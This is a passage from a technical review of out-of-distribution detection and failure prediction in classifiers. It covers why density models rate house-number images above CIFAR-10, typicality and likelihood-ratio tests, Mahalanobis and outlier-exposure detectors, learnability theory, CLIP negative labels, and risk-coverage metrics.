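Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that deep generative models can give unfamiliar pictures a higher density than familiar ones. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures, and measured the average of −log₂ *p*(*x*) per pixel value, in bits. A lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 bits, while SVHN pictures of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per picture, or a density about 2<sup>3,300</sup> times higher for a typical house number than for a typical CIFAR-10 picture.

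The same happened with a flow trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNNs had the same problem. Averaging five flows made almost no difference, and the gap was there throughout training. But a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the variance of the pixels. Suppose a model treats each pixel value as a standard Gaussian, which happens to fit the training data perfectly. For other data with the same mean and a variance of *s*², the average log density per value is

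$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$$

Any data with *s*² below 1 therefore gets a higher average density than the training data. Pictures of house numbers have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for flows whose volume term is the same for every input, using an approximation that holds only near the mean. If the result is right, moving pixels towards mid-grey should raise a picture's density. In their tests it did, and pictures of a single colour had the highest density.

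Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, look instead at what flows learn, and prove that the training objective doesn't determine the density of unfamiliar pictures. For any bounded density and any finite training set, another density agrees with it on every training picture and is as high as one likes on any chosen set of other pictures. The model's architecture and training procedure therefore determine which density it learns. In the flows they studied, each layer transforms one part of the picture using a prediction from the rest, and accurate predictions lead to a high density. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so a flow that learns to predict pixels in photographs of clothing can also predict them in handwritten digits.

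To rule out this shortcut, Kirichenko and colleagues made each layer predict the top half of a picture from the bottom half, or the reverse. A flow trained only on clothing still reproduced the halves of handwritten digits almost perfectly from its second layer on, because the first layer had encoded information about one half in the other. Limiting the capacity of the prediction networks gave clothing a higher density than digits, but a flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces. Flows can learn to separate two collections when training explicitly lowers the density of one of them, so the failure isn't due to an inability to represent the difference.

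### Density depends on the coordinates

Better learning may not be enough, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. A density is an amount of probability per unit of volume, so it changes when one measures the same things on a different scale. If *z* = *g*(*x*) is an invertible change of scale in one dimension, then

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|g'(x)|}$$

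For example, let a brightness *x* between 0 and 1 have density 2*x*. A brightness of 0.9 has density 1.8, and a brightness of 0.1 has density 0.2, so the dim value looks anomalous. If the camera records *z* = *x*³ instead, the density of *z* is 2/(3*x*), which is 0.74 for the bright value and 6.67 for the dim one. The bright value now looks anomalous, even though *z* carries the same information as *x*.

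Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can give every point almost any density. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They conclude that density-based detection depends on a choice of representation that engineers rarely justify.

Le Lan and Dinh's proofs assume that the true density is positive everywhere. If the source of CIFAR-10 could never produce a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero in any coordinates, and the failure would be due to imperfect learning. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the pictures makes the density positive everywhere. Their result shows that a perfect density model can't guarantee anomaly detection, but not that coordinates caused the failure with house numbers. The variance and the architecture are more specific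 explanations for that failure.

The Mahalanobis detector also depends on the choice of coordinates, because its distance corresponds to a log density over features. Rescaling or rotating the features leaves the distances unchanged, since the covariance matrix changes to match, but a nonlinear change can alter how the detector ranks inputs. Still, the features come from training on a task, which gives some reason to think that distances between them are relevant to that task.

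### Typicality

Even in fixed coordinates, the points of highest density may be points that almost never occur. Take a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, whose log density is

$$\log p(x) = -500 \log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$$

For a typical sample *x* from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance from the origin, ‖*x*‖², is close to 1,000, because it is a sum of 1,000 terms that each average 1. The log density is therefore about 500 nats (units of the natural logarithm) higher at the origin than at a typical sample, which makes the density higher by a factor of roughly 10<sup>217</sup>. Yet nearly all samples lie about √1000, or 31.6, from the origin, because there is vastly more space at that distance than near the origin. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but actual sequences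 contain about 600 heads.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers might be like the origin in this example. Their test flags inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. For a batch of *M* inputs, it checks whether

$$\left| \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H \right| > \epsilon$$

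where *H* is the average of −log *p*(*x*) over the training data, and ε comes from repeated samples of familiar pictures held back from training. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, while flagging only 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

But the test can't work when the two kinds of picture have similar densities. For a flow trained on faces, the densities of CIFAR-10 pictures matched those of faces almost exactly, so no threshold could have separated them reliably. Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. Testing in batches is also a problem for the fourth requirement of a reality monitor, because a single result for ten pictures doesn't show which perceptual state is at fault.

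### Likelihood ratios

Another repair compares two densities. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), which introduced a test based on the DNA of unfamiliar bacteria, attributes much of the trouble to background statistics that have little to do with what makes the data distinctive. The remedy is to train a second model to capture the background and subtract its log density:

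$$\text{score}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_{\text{bg}}(x)$$

The second model can learn from randomly altered copies of the training data. A plain background that makes a picture easy to predict should then raise both densities, so its effect should largely cancel in their ratio. The ratio also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing them multiplies both densities by the same factor.

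Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the repair by comparing the scores that perfect models would give. A density would rank inputs in the same order as an ideal discriminator between the training data and uniform random noise, while a likelihood ratio would rank them in the same order as an ideal discriminator between the training data and the background data. Photographs of trucks and house numbers both look nothing like random noise, so there is little reason to expect a density to tell them apart.

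The ratio also distinguishes rare inputs from unfamiliar ones. In a one-dimensional example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2, and both have a variance of 1. The log ratio of the familiar density to the unfamiliar one is 2 − 2*x*. An input at *x* = −3 is very rare among familiar data, so a density detector would flag it, but it is about 3,000 times more likely under the familiar distribution than the unfamiliar one. This helps explain why a more accurate density model can be a worse detector.

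Someone has to choose the background, however. Le Lan and Dinh consider this an advantage because it makes explicit an assumption that is hidden in a plain density, but they concede that the choice amounts to a guess about how anomalies are distributed. If the guess is wrong, the score compares the input with the wrong alternative.

### Reading the input and reading the state

A density model of images is separate from the classifier, so engineers could replace or remove the classifier without changing any of the model's scores. Replacing the classifier would, however, change the scores from a Mahalanobis detector.

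The Mahalanobis distance also depends on the picture, because the network computes the hidden features from it, but the distance can change without the picture changing if something interferes with the network. If an engineer adds noise to the hidden features and leaves the picture alone, the Mahalanobis distance changes but the density of the picture doesn't. The second requirement, a judgement directed at internal states, calls for at least this much sensitivity to the state, because the internal activity that a reality monitor has to catch often has no matching stimulus.

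What a detector reads can matter more than how it computes its score. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the same kind of flow to the 1,792 features that an image network called EfficientNet computes from each picture, instead of to the picture's 3,072 pixel values. A flow trained on the features of faces then separated them from those of house numbers with an AUROC close to 1, although a flow trained on pixels gave house numbers the higher density. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC for house numbers was only 0.73, but their average density was at least lower. The features are still high-dimensional, so the improvement probably comes from their content. (Researchers also use the density of features to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to what a model has not learned.)

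In this experiment, EfficientNet supplied the features but was not the system being studied. A detector that takes its features from a separate network measures that network's state. It monitors another system's perception only if that system relies on the same features.

Even a detector that reads the right state can use only the distinctions that state contains. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. It had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and their features largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. When a dog produces typical cat features, the representation is clearly unreliable, but its distance to the nearest class mean is small.

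The car whose camera has failed would be difficult for a density model as well as for a detector that reads the leftover features. If the camera sends black frames, a flow might well give them a higher density than real roads, since uniform pictures had the highest density in the experiments on CIFAR-10. A typicality test on the pixels could flag the black frames for their unusually high density, but its score would be the same whether the planning software was still using the leftover features or had already discarded them.

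## How well do these detectors recognise unusual inputs?

Anomaly detectors recognise unusual inputs fairly well when they look very different from the training data, and much less well when they look similar to it. Most of the OpenOOD results for softmax confidence and the energy score follow this pattern. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to test whether a specialised OOD score improves on softmax confidence alone when a system must decide which labels to accept. The specialised score helped clearly with far-OOD images but only marginally with near-OOD ones.

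Engineers usually respond to results like these by looking for a better score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that no score from a classifier trained only on familiar data will fully solve the problem.

### Atypical features and different sources

The Mahalanobis distance indicates whether an input's features are atypical, and softmax confidence indicates whether the classifier is undecided. Neither directly measures whether the input came from a different source than the training data. These three properties often occur together, but not always.

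In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. The network labelled the dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. It had only needed to learn features that separate cars from trucks, and dogs happened to fall on the truck side. A confidence threshold cannot separate two groups of pictures that produce the same spread of confidence scores.

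A Mahalanobis detector has a similar problem when the features themselves overlap, as with the dogs that looked like cats to a classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. To find out how common this is, the researchers took four networks trained on ImageNet-1K and three sets of unfamiliar pictures. ImageNet-OOD contains classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection that don't overlap with the thousand familiar ones, Textures contains close-ups of surfaces and patterns, and iNaturalist contains photographs of living species. For each network and set they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the hidden features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. An ordinary detector has no unfamiliar pictures to learn from, so they treated the oracle's performance on new pictures as a ceiling for any detector that uses those features:

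$$\text{irreducible error} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{oracle}}$$

On the harder sets, even the oracle confused some familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Calling these errors "irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate features that a flat one can't.

Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to the comparison. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which features vary most, on familiar and unfamiliar pictures together. They kept whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the Mahalanobis detector its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the two vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But choosing the directions requires the unfamiliar pictures, and the choice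 doesn't carry over to other datasets. The 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, reports a similar gap in 19 settings that covered documents, text and images. Balachandran measured how a network's representation changes when some of its attention heads are switched off. Using these measurements, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted to familiar data alone closed the gap, though its size varied a lot. For posts from a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the labelled classifier scored 0.88. For office memos, a plain Mahalanobis detector scored 0.937 and the labelled classifier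 0.985.

### Undecided about familiar pictures, confident about strange ones

Many ImageNet pictures show more than one thing, such as a dog on a sofa, but the dataset gives each a single label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* used human annotations of how many labels apply to compare these multi-label pictures with ImageNet-OOD. Scores based on the logits separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The multi-label pictures are in-distribution by definition, and the network may represent them correctly. The classifier is undecided because it has to choose one label when more than one is correct.

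The opposite error happens with the "striped" class in Textures. ResNet-50 labels many of these pictures with very high confidence, and every logit-based score tested was close to chance. Across fourteen networks and the three unfamiliar sets, the average FPR@95 was over 60% for each of softmax confidence, energy, the top logit and the entropy of the probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are). Individual results differed widely. With entropy, the largest DINOv2 network, which learned from internet-scale data, accepted 33% of Textures, while ResNet-18 accepted 86% of ImageNet-OOD.

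These figures make the detectors look worse than an AUROC would, because FPR@95 is measured at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar pictures followed two Gaussians with equal variance, an FPR@95 of 60% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.84. Such a detector would usually rate a familiar picture as more familiar than an unfamiliar one, but at that threshold it would still accept 60% of unfamiliar pictures.

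The researchers also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training data, Multi-NLI, cover many genres, and it was 96% accurate on them. With sentences from SNLI, which come from image captions, the FPR@95 was about 95%, no better than random scores would give. With QNLI, adapted from questions about Wikipedia, it was 83% to 88% in the results table, although the text gives a higher figure. But SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the change from Multi-NLI to SNLI is a covariate shift, and BART may well label most of the SNLI sentences correctly. Accepting them counts as a failure to detect a new source, but it could be the right decision if the aim is to judge whether to trust the model.

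### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

Giving a classifier an extra class for everything else can catch some unusual inputs, but it can miss those that resemble a class the classifier has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a test in which a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "everything else". The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but often failed to put hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines, in that class.

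Bitterwolf and colleagues give a more favourable account of this approach. They call two detection scores equivalent if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Equivalent scores rank all inputs in the same order, so they have the same AUROC and the same FPR@95 on any test. For ideal classifiers, three scores are equivalent: the fine-tuned energy, the probability of the extra class (with its sign reversed), and the output of a binary discriminator trained to tell familiar pictures from outliers. All three rank inputs by the probability *q*(*x*) that they came from the familiar data. No score can do better if the outliers met in use come from the same source as those in training. The equivalence holds only at the optimum, which real training may never reach.

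They also trained these methods under the same conditions, using the large photograph collection OpenImages as the outliers. The table gives the FPR@95 on average and for the hardest comparison, where each CIFAR collection is the unfamiliar data for the other.

| Method | CIFAR-10 familiar: average | CIFAR-10 familiar: CIFAR-100 pictures | CIFAR-100 familiar: average | CIFAR-100 familiar: CIFAR-10 pictures |
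|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no outliers | 53% | 60% | 68% | 81% |
| Outlier exposure | 15% | 54% | 35% | 85% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 19% | 66% | 36% | 93% |
| Extra class | 19% | 72% | 31% | 94% |
| Binary discriminator | 20% | 78% | 32% | 95% |

Training with outliers greatly improved the averages, and several methods rejected every picture of random noise. In the hardest comparison, however, it mostly worsened results, and on CIFAR-100 the binary discriminator did no better than chance. This is likely because both CIFAR collections are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. A discriminator that has learned the general look of that collection will accept pictures from either subset, and this one also accepted 85% of pictures from Tiny Images itself. In a sense it classified the pictures correctly by source, but the benchmark tested whether it could distinguish their classes. Bitterwolf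 and colleagues recommend multiplying *q*(*x*) by the classifier's confidence when the outliers are hard to anticipate, which lowered the 95% to 83%.

Outlier training can also make the classifier itself less accurate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure detected most new classes better, but its accuracy fell by over 10% on covariate shifts, such as blurred pictures and photographs of the same classes from other collections. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures also fell. That second loss is avoidable, since Bitterwolf and colleagues, using different outliers, measured 95.1% with outlier exposure and 95.2% without. They did not test accuracy under covariate shift. Outlier exposure conflicts with accuracy under covariate shift because it trains a network to be undecided about pictures outside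 the training set, and some pictures the network meets later will be odd-looking examples of classes it knows.

### More data, larger models and better densities

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that epistemic uncertainty doesn't measure whether an input is unfamiliar, though many engineers expect it to be a better guide to this than softmax confidence. One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to measure how much predictions disagree across all the parameter values that fit the training data. The paper's objection is that more in-distribution data rules out more of these values until almost no disagreement remains, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In its experiment, a Bayesian final layer learned to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a ResNet-18. As the training set grew, the layer's performance at detecting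 unfamiliar inputs declined towards that of an ordinary final layer.

The argument depends on the model. A linear layer has few parameters, and enough familiar data will determine them all. A more flexible model can represent many functions that agree on familiar inputs but disagree elsewhere, however much familiar data there is. Its epistemic uncertainty can therefore persist on unfamiliar inputs, though this is still uncertainty about labels rather than about where an input came from.

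Larger models and broader pre-training help. Across 54 networks, those that classified ImageNet more accurately generally also detected unfamiliar pictures better, and the relation was nearly linear at low and middling accuracies. However, the oracle's error shrank very slowly with scale and was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD for the largest DINOv2 network. A few networks did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. Their pre-training had included ImageNet-21K, the collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes, so the supposedly unfamiliar classes were not new to them. This makes the test unfair, but it also supports using broad pre-training in practice, because a network that has learned more kinds of thing has features that separate more of them.

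Better density models are a less promising route. In the one-dimensional example, the familiar data are centred on 0 and the unfamiliar data on 2. Suppose a detector scores each input by its density under a Gaussian model with mean μ. The true model, μ = 0, gives an AUROC of 0.855. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model describes the familiar data increasingly badly, but the AUROC rises to 0.921, the highest any score can achieve. This is because a model centred far to the left ranks inputs from left to right, which is the right order when all the unfamiliar data lie on one side.

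Something similar happened with real features when the researchers fitted the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussians to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features. They gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into ordinary Euclidean distance. The fit to new pictures of familiar kinds got worse at every step, but the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD improved. Among normalizing flows trained on faces, the ones that fitted best were not the best at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures. A large diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist pictures reasonably well but failed badly on Textures, probably because it could remove noise from textures accurately without having trained on them.

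### When is detection possible at all?

If we knew the distributions of both sources, the best score would be the likelihood ratio *p*<sub>out</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*). *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, and that the ratio doesn't depend on the classifier's task. A detector usually has samples only from *p*<sub>in</sub>, so it needs an assumption about *p*<sub>out</sub>.

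Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), worked out which assumptions are enough. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar data, gets as close as one likes to the best achievable error as the data grow, for every pair of sources under consideration. Let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs in use. A necessary condition is that the lowest achievable error is a straight line in α:

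$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here *h* is a decision rule, *R*<sup>in</sup> and *R*<sup>out</sup> are its error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and *R*<sup>α</sup> is the weighted average of the two.

This condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and unfamiliar ones between 1 and 3, so that half of each falls between 1 and 2. If unfamiliar inputs make up less than half of the total (α < ½), accepting everything in the overlap gives the lowest error, α/2. If they make up more than half, rejecting everything in the overlap does, with an error of (1 − α)/2. The lowest error therefore rises until α = ½ and then falls. But an algorithm trained only on familiar data can't learn α, so it must use one rule for every α. The error of a single rule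 is a straight line in α, so it can't match the lowest error at every α.

Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because a finite sample never shows exactly where the familiar inputs end. For fully connected networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but there are about 10<sup>7,398</sup> of CIFAR-10's size, so this is no practical guarantee. They also conclude that far-OOD detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in class and style, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to AUROC, with similar impossibility results and exceptions.

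*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) is somewhat more hopeful. It lets the amount of training data required depend on the source, whereas the stricter definition sets one limit for all sources. Garov and Chaudhuri confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is still not enough to make detection learnable, but they show that a gap wider than some known distance τ is. Their method accepts an input only if no pair of sources consistent with the training data could make it unfamiliar. When the gap is known, this means accepting everything within τ of a training example, which is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector. The theory is consistent with the benchmark results, in which far-OOD inputs are the manageable case, but it does not establish whether a given network's features contain such a gap.

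### Describing the unfamiliar in words

Detectors built on vision-language models use language to judge whether an input is unfamiliar. Most start from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million picture-caption pairs to place pictures and matching texts close together in a shared space. To classify a picture, one writes out the class names and picks the one closest to the picture in that space. *Maximum concept matching* uses the similarity between the picture and the class names as its detection score. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it as an early method of this kind.

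NegLabel adds "negative" labels, names of things that are not among the familiar classes. As *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) explains, it takes them from a large body of text and keeps those least similar to the familiar names. If *h*(*x*, *y*) is the scaled similarity between picture *x* and label *y*, the basic score is the share of the softmax that goes to familiar labels:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in \text{familiar}} e^{h(x,y)}}{\sum_{y \in \text{familiar}} e^{h(x,y)} + \sum_{y \in \text{negative}} e^{h(x,y)}}$$

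Suppose a teapot has similarities of 20, 19 and 19 to "dog", "cat" and "horse". Among these three labels, "dog" gets a probability of 0.58. Adding the negative labels "kettle", with a similarity of 25, and "bridge", with 18, reduces the combined probability of the three familiar labels from 1 to about 0.01.

This partly answers the objection that detectors measure the wrong thing, because the score compares the familiar with an explicit alternative. The method is like adding an extra class made from words, and *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that it needs no training on familiar pictures. It has the same weakness as an extra class, since somebody still has to guess what will turn up. *NegAS* (2026), a method for detecting objects within a picture, uses a language model to propose negative labels and then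 discards those, such as "school bus" and "sofa", that are too close to the familiar ones. This avoids rejecting familiar objects by mistake, but it also removes the labels that would have described near-OOD objects.

### Is "unusual" the right word?

A teapot isn't unusual for CLIP, which was probably trained on thousands of pictures of them. The detector flags this one only because "teapot" isn't on a list that an engineer wrote. Being off the list is also different from being rare. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a hypothetical training set with a thousand breeds of dog and ten of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half cats, a density model that captures the breeds will rate each dog a hundred times less likely than each cat. A detector meant to find other animals should ignore that difference, but nothing in the data indicates that it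 should.

Benchmarks can also mislabel familiar inputs as OOD. Balachandran first measured an AUROC of 0.326 for office memos, far below chance. The benchmark split labelled memos as OOD, but the network had trained on them and the detector had used them as familiar data. Accepting them was therefore correct. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Balachandran also cites a 2023 audit of ImageNet benchmarks, which found that more than half the pictures in some OOD test sets contained objects from familiar classes.

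"Flags unusual inputs" is therefore only a loose description of what these detectors do. Softmax confidence flags inputs that leave the classifier undecided, including ordinary photographs of a dog on a sofa, and a Mahalanobis detector flags inputs whose features are unlike those of the training pictures. Detectors trained with outliers do compare sources, but only the familiar source with the particular outliers they learned from. According to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), different shifts all end up in the same tail of the scores, so an engineer can't tell from a flag whether the picture shows a new class or a familiar one in poor light.

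This inaccuracy matters less for the comparison with a reality monitor than it does for engineering. Someone who sees a strange animal for the first time is still seeing something real, so a reality monitor that rejected the experience because it was new would be faulty. The detectors do at least assess the system's internal state, as the second requirement specifies, by checking whether features are atypical or a classifier is uncertain. But the dogs that passed as trucks produced an incorrect state that was neither atypical nor uncertain.

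## Do the scores predict when the model's own classification is wrong?

Softmax confidence predicts a classifier's mistakes well above chance, and most scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs predict them less well. Failure prediction means using a confidence score to tell a model's wrong outputs from its right ones. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version, in which every input belongs to one of the model's training classes and a perfect score would rank every correct label above every wrong one.

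Selective classification puts such a score to use. The system gives its label only if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise withholds it, perhaps passing the picture to a person. If *m*(*x*) is the label, *g*(*x*) the score and τ the threshold, the output is

$$(m, g)(x) = \begin{cases} m(x) & \text{if } g(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{no answer} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

OOD detection and failure prediction both apply a threshold to a score, often the same one, but researchers evaluate them differently. An OOD benchmark marks each picture as familiar or unfamiliar, regardless of the classifier. For failure prediction, researchers mark whether the classifier labeled each picture correctly, so the marks change when engineers replace the classifier.

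### Usual and unusual inputs, right and wrong labels

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should detect inputs outside the model's scope, meaning those the model gets wrong, instead of inputs outside the training distribution. To illustrate the difference, they brightened CIFAR-10 pictures in steps and gave them to a ResNet-34 classifier.

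| Input and label | Picture | Ideal OOD detector | Ideal failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, right | An unaltered cat, labelled "cat" | Accepts | Accepts |
| Usual, wrong | An unaltered frog, labelled "ship" | Accepts | Rejects |
| Unusual, right | A cat at the highest brightness, labelled "cat" | Rejects | Accepts |
| Unusual, wrong | A brightened dog, labelled "plane" | Rejects | Rejects |

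The classifier got 93.7% of the unaltered pictures right, 80.4% after the first increase in brightness and 37.9% at the highest brightness. These figures don't determine the point at which a picture becomes OOD, so someone has to choose one. It is usually clearer whether a label is right, though Guérin and colleagues wonder if the brightest picture of the dog still shows a dog.

A perfect OOD detector would catch every mistake a classifier makes on new classes, but none of its mistakes on the classes it was trained on. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a classifier of apes and bears. The detector would reject a picture of a meerkat but accept a picture of an ape that the classifier had labelled as a bear.

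Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew where each picture came from. They used two network designs and 27 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar data. In most of the 18 tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar pictures were altered versions of familiar ones, and it rejected many correct labels.

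The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar pictures the test contains. If a share α of inputs belongs to new classes, and the classifier mislabels a share *e* of the rest, a perfect OOD detector catches this share of all errors:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\,e}$$

With *e* = 6%, the detector catches 94% of errors when half the inputs belong to new classes, but only 14% when one in a hundred does. Zhu and colleagues expect most inputs to a deployed system to come from known classes, so 14% may be more realistic.

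### Risk and coverage

A threshold on a confidence score trades the number of answers against their accuracy. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a classifier labels five pictures, and a score ranks them from most to least confident as right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Lowering the threshold accepts them one at a time:

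| Pictures accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC), as defined in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), is the average of the risks in the last column. It is 0.197 here, and lower is better. A score that ranked both errors at the bottom would have an AURC of 0.130, the lowest possible for a classifier with two errors in five predictions.

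AUROC can also measure failure prediction, where it is the probability that a random correct label scores higher than a random wrong one. The example has six pairs of a correct and a wrong label, and the correct label scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. Jaeger and colleagues favour AURC because some methods alter the classifier as well as the score. A method that made the classifier commit extra, easily detected mistakes could raise its AUROC, but those mistakes would worsen its AURC. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, prefer AUROC because a more accurate classifier can have a lower (better) AURC even if its confidence is no better at identifying mistakes. AURC suits an engineer who wants few undetected errors. AUROC is more useful for the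 comparison with a reality monitor because it comes closer to separating the quality of the monitoring from the quality of the perception, as meta-d' is meant to do in research on human confidence.

AURC also gives great weight to the most confident mistakes. With five pictures, an error on the one ranked most confident adds 0.457 to the average, while an error on the one ranked least confident adds only 0.040. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) concludes that AURC fails key requirements for such a measure and proposes a replacement called AUGRC. But most of the published comparisons use AURC or AUROC.

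Neither measure requires the scores to be accurate probabilities. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that gave identical labels. The first model's confidence *p* matched its chance of being right, and the second's was 0.9 + 0.1*p*, which is never below 90%. The second model was overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.45, compared with 0.02 for the first. Both had an AUROC of 0.82 because their confidence scores ranked the labels in the same order.

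### Comparisons from 2022 to 2024

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from research on OOD detection, failure prediction and uncertainty, three fields that had mostly used separate tests. Their six datasets included wildlife-camera photographs and tissue slides as well as the CIFAR collections. They tested each classifier on ordinary pictures, corrupted pictures, unseen varieties of known classes (such as a kind of ape missing from the training data) and new classes. The table gives some of their results for a vision transformer, as AURC multiplied by 1,000.

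| Familiar data and test | Softmax | Top logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras, ordinary pictures | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary pictures | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted pictures | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| Object photographs, unseen varieties | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers, unseen digits | 147 | 146 | 124 |

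Softmax confidence, computed once or averaged over repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, was best or nearly best on all tests except those with new classes. The OOD scores did better on some of the new-class tests. Jaeger and colleagues removed the classifier's mistakes about familiar classes from those tests, so accepting such mistakes did not worsen a detector's results there.

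They also found that rounding can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. Computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits, which rounds many of a very confident classifier's probabilities to exactly 1, so those pictures can no longer be ranked. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, going from 32 to 64 bits raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949. Rounding may therefore explain part of some published advantages over softmax.

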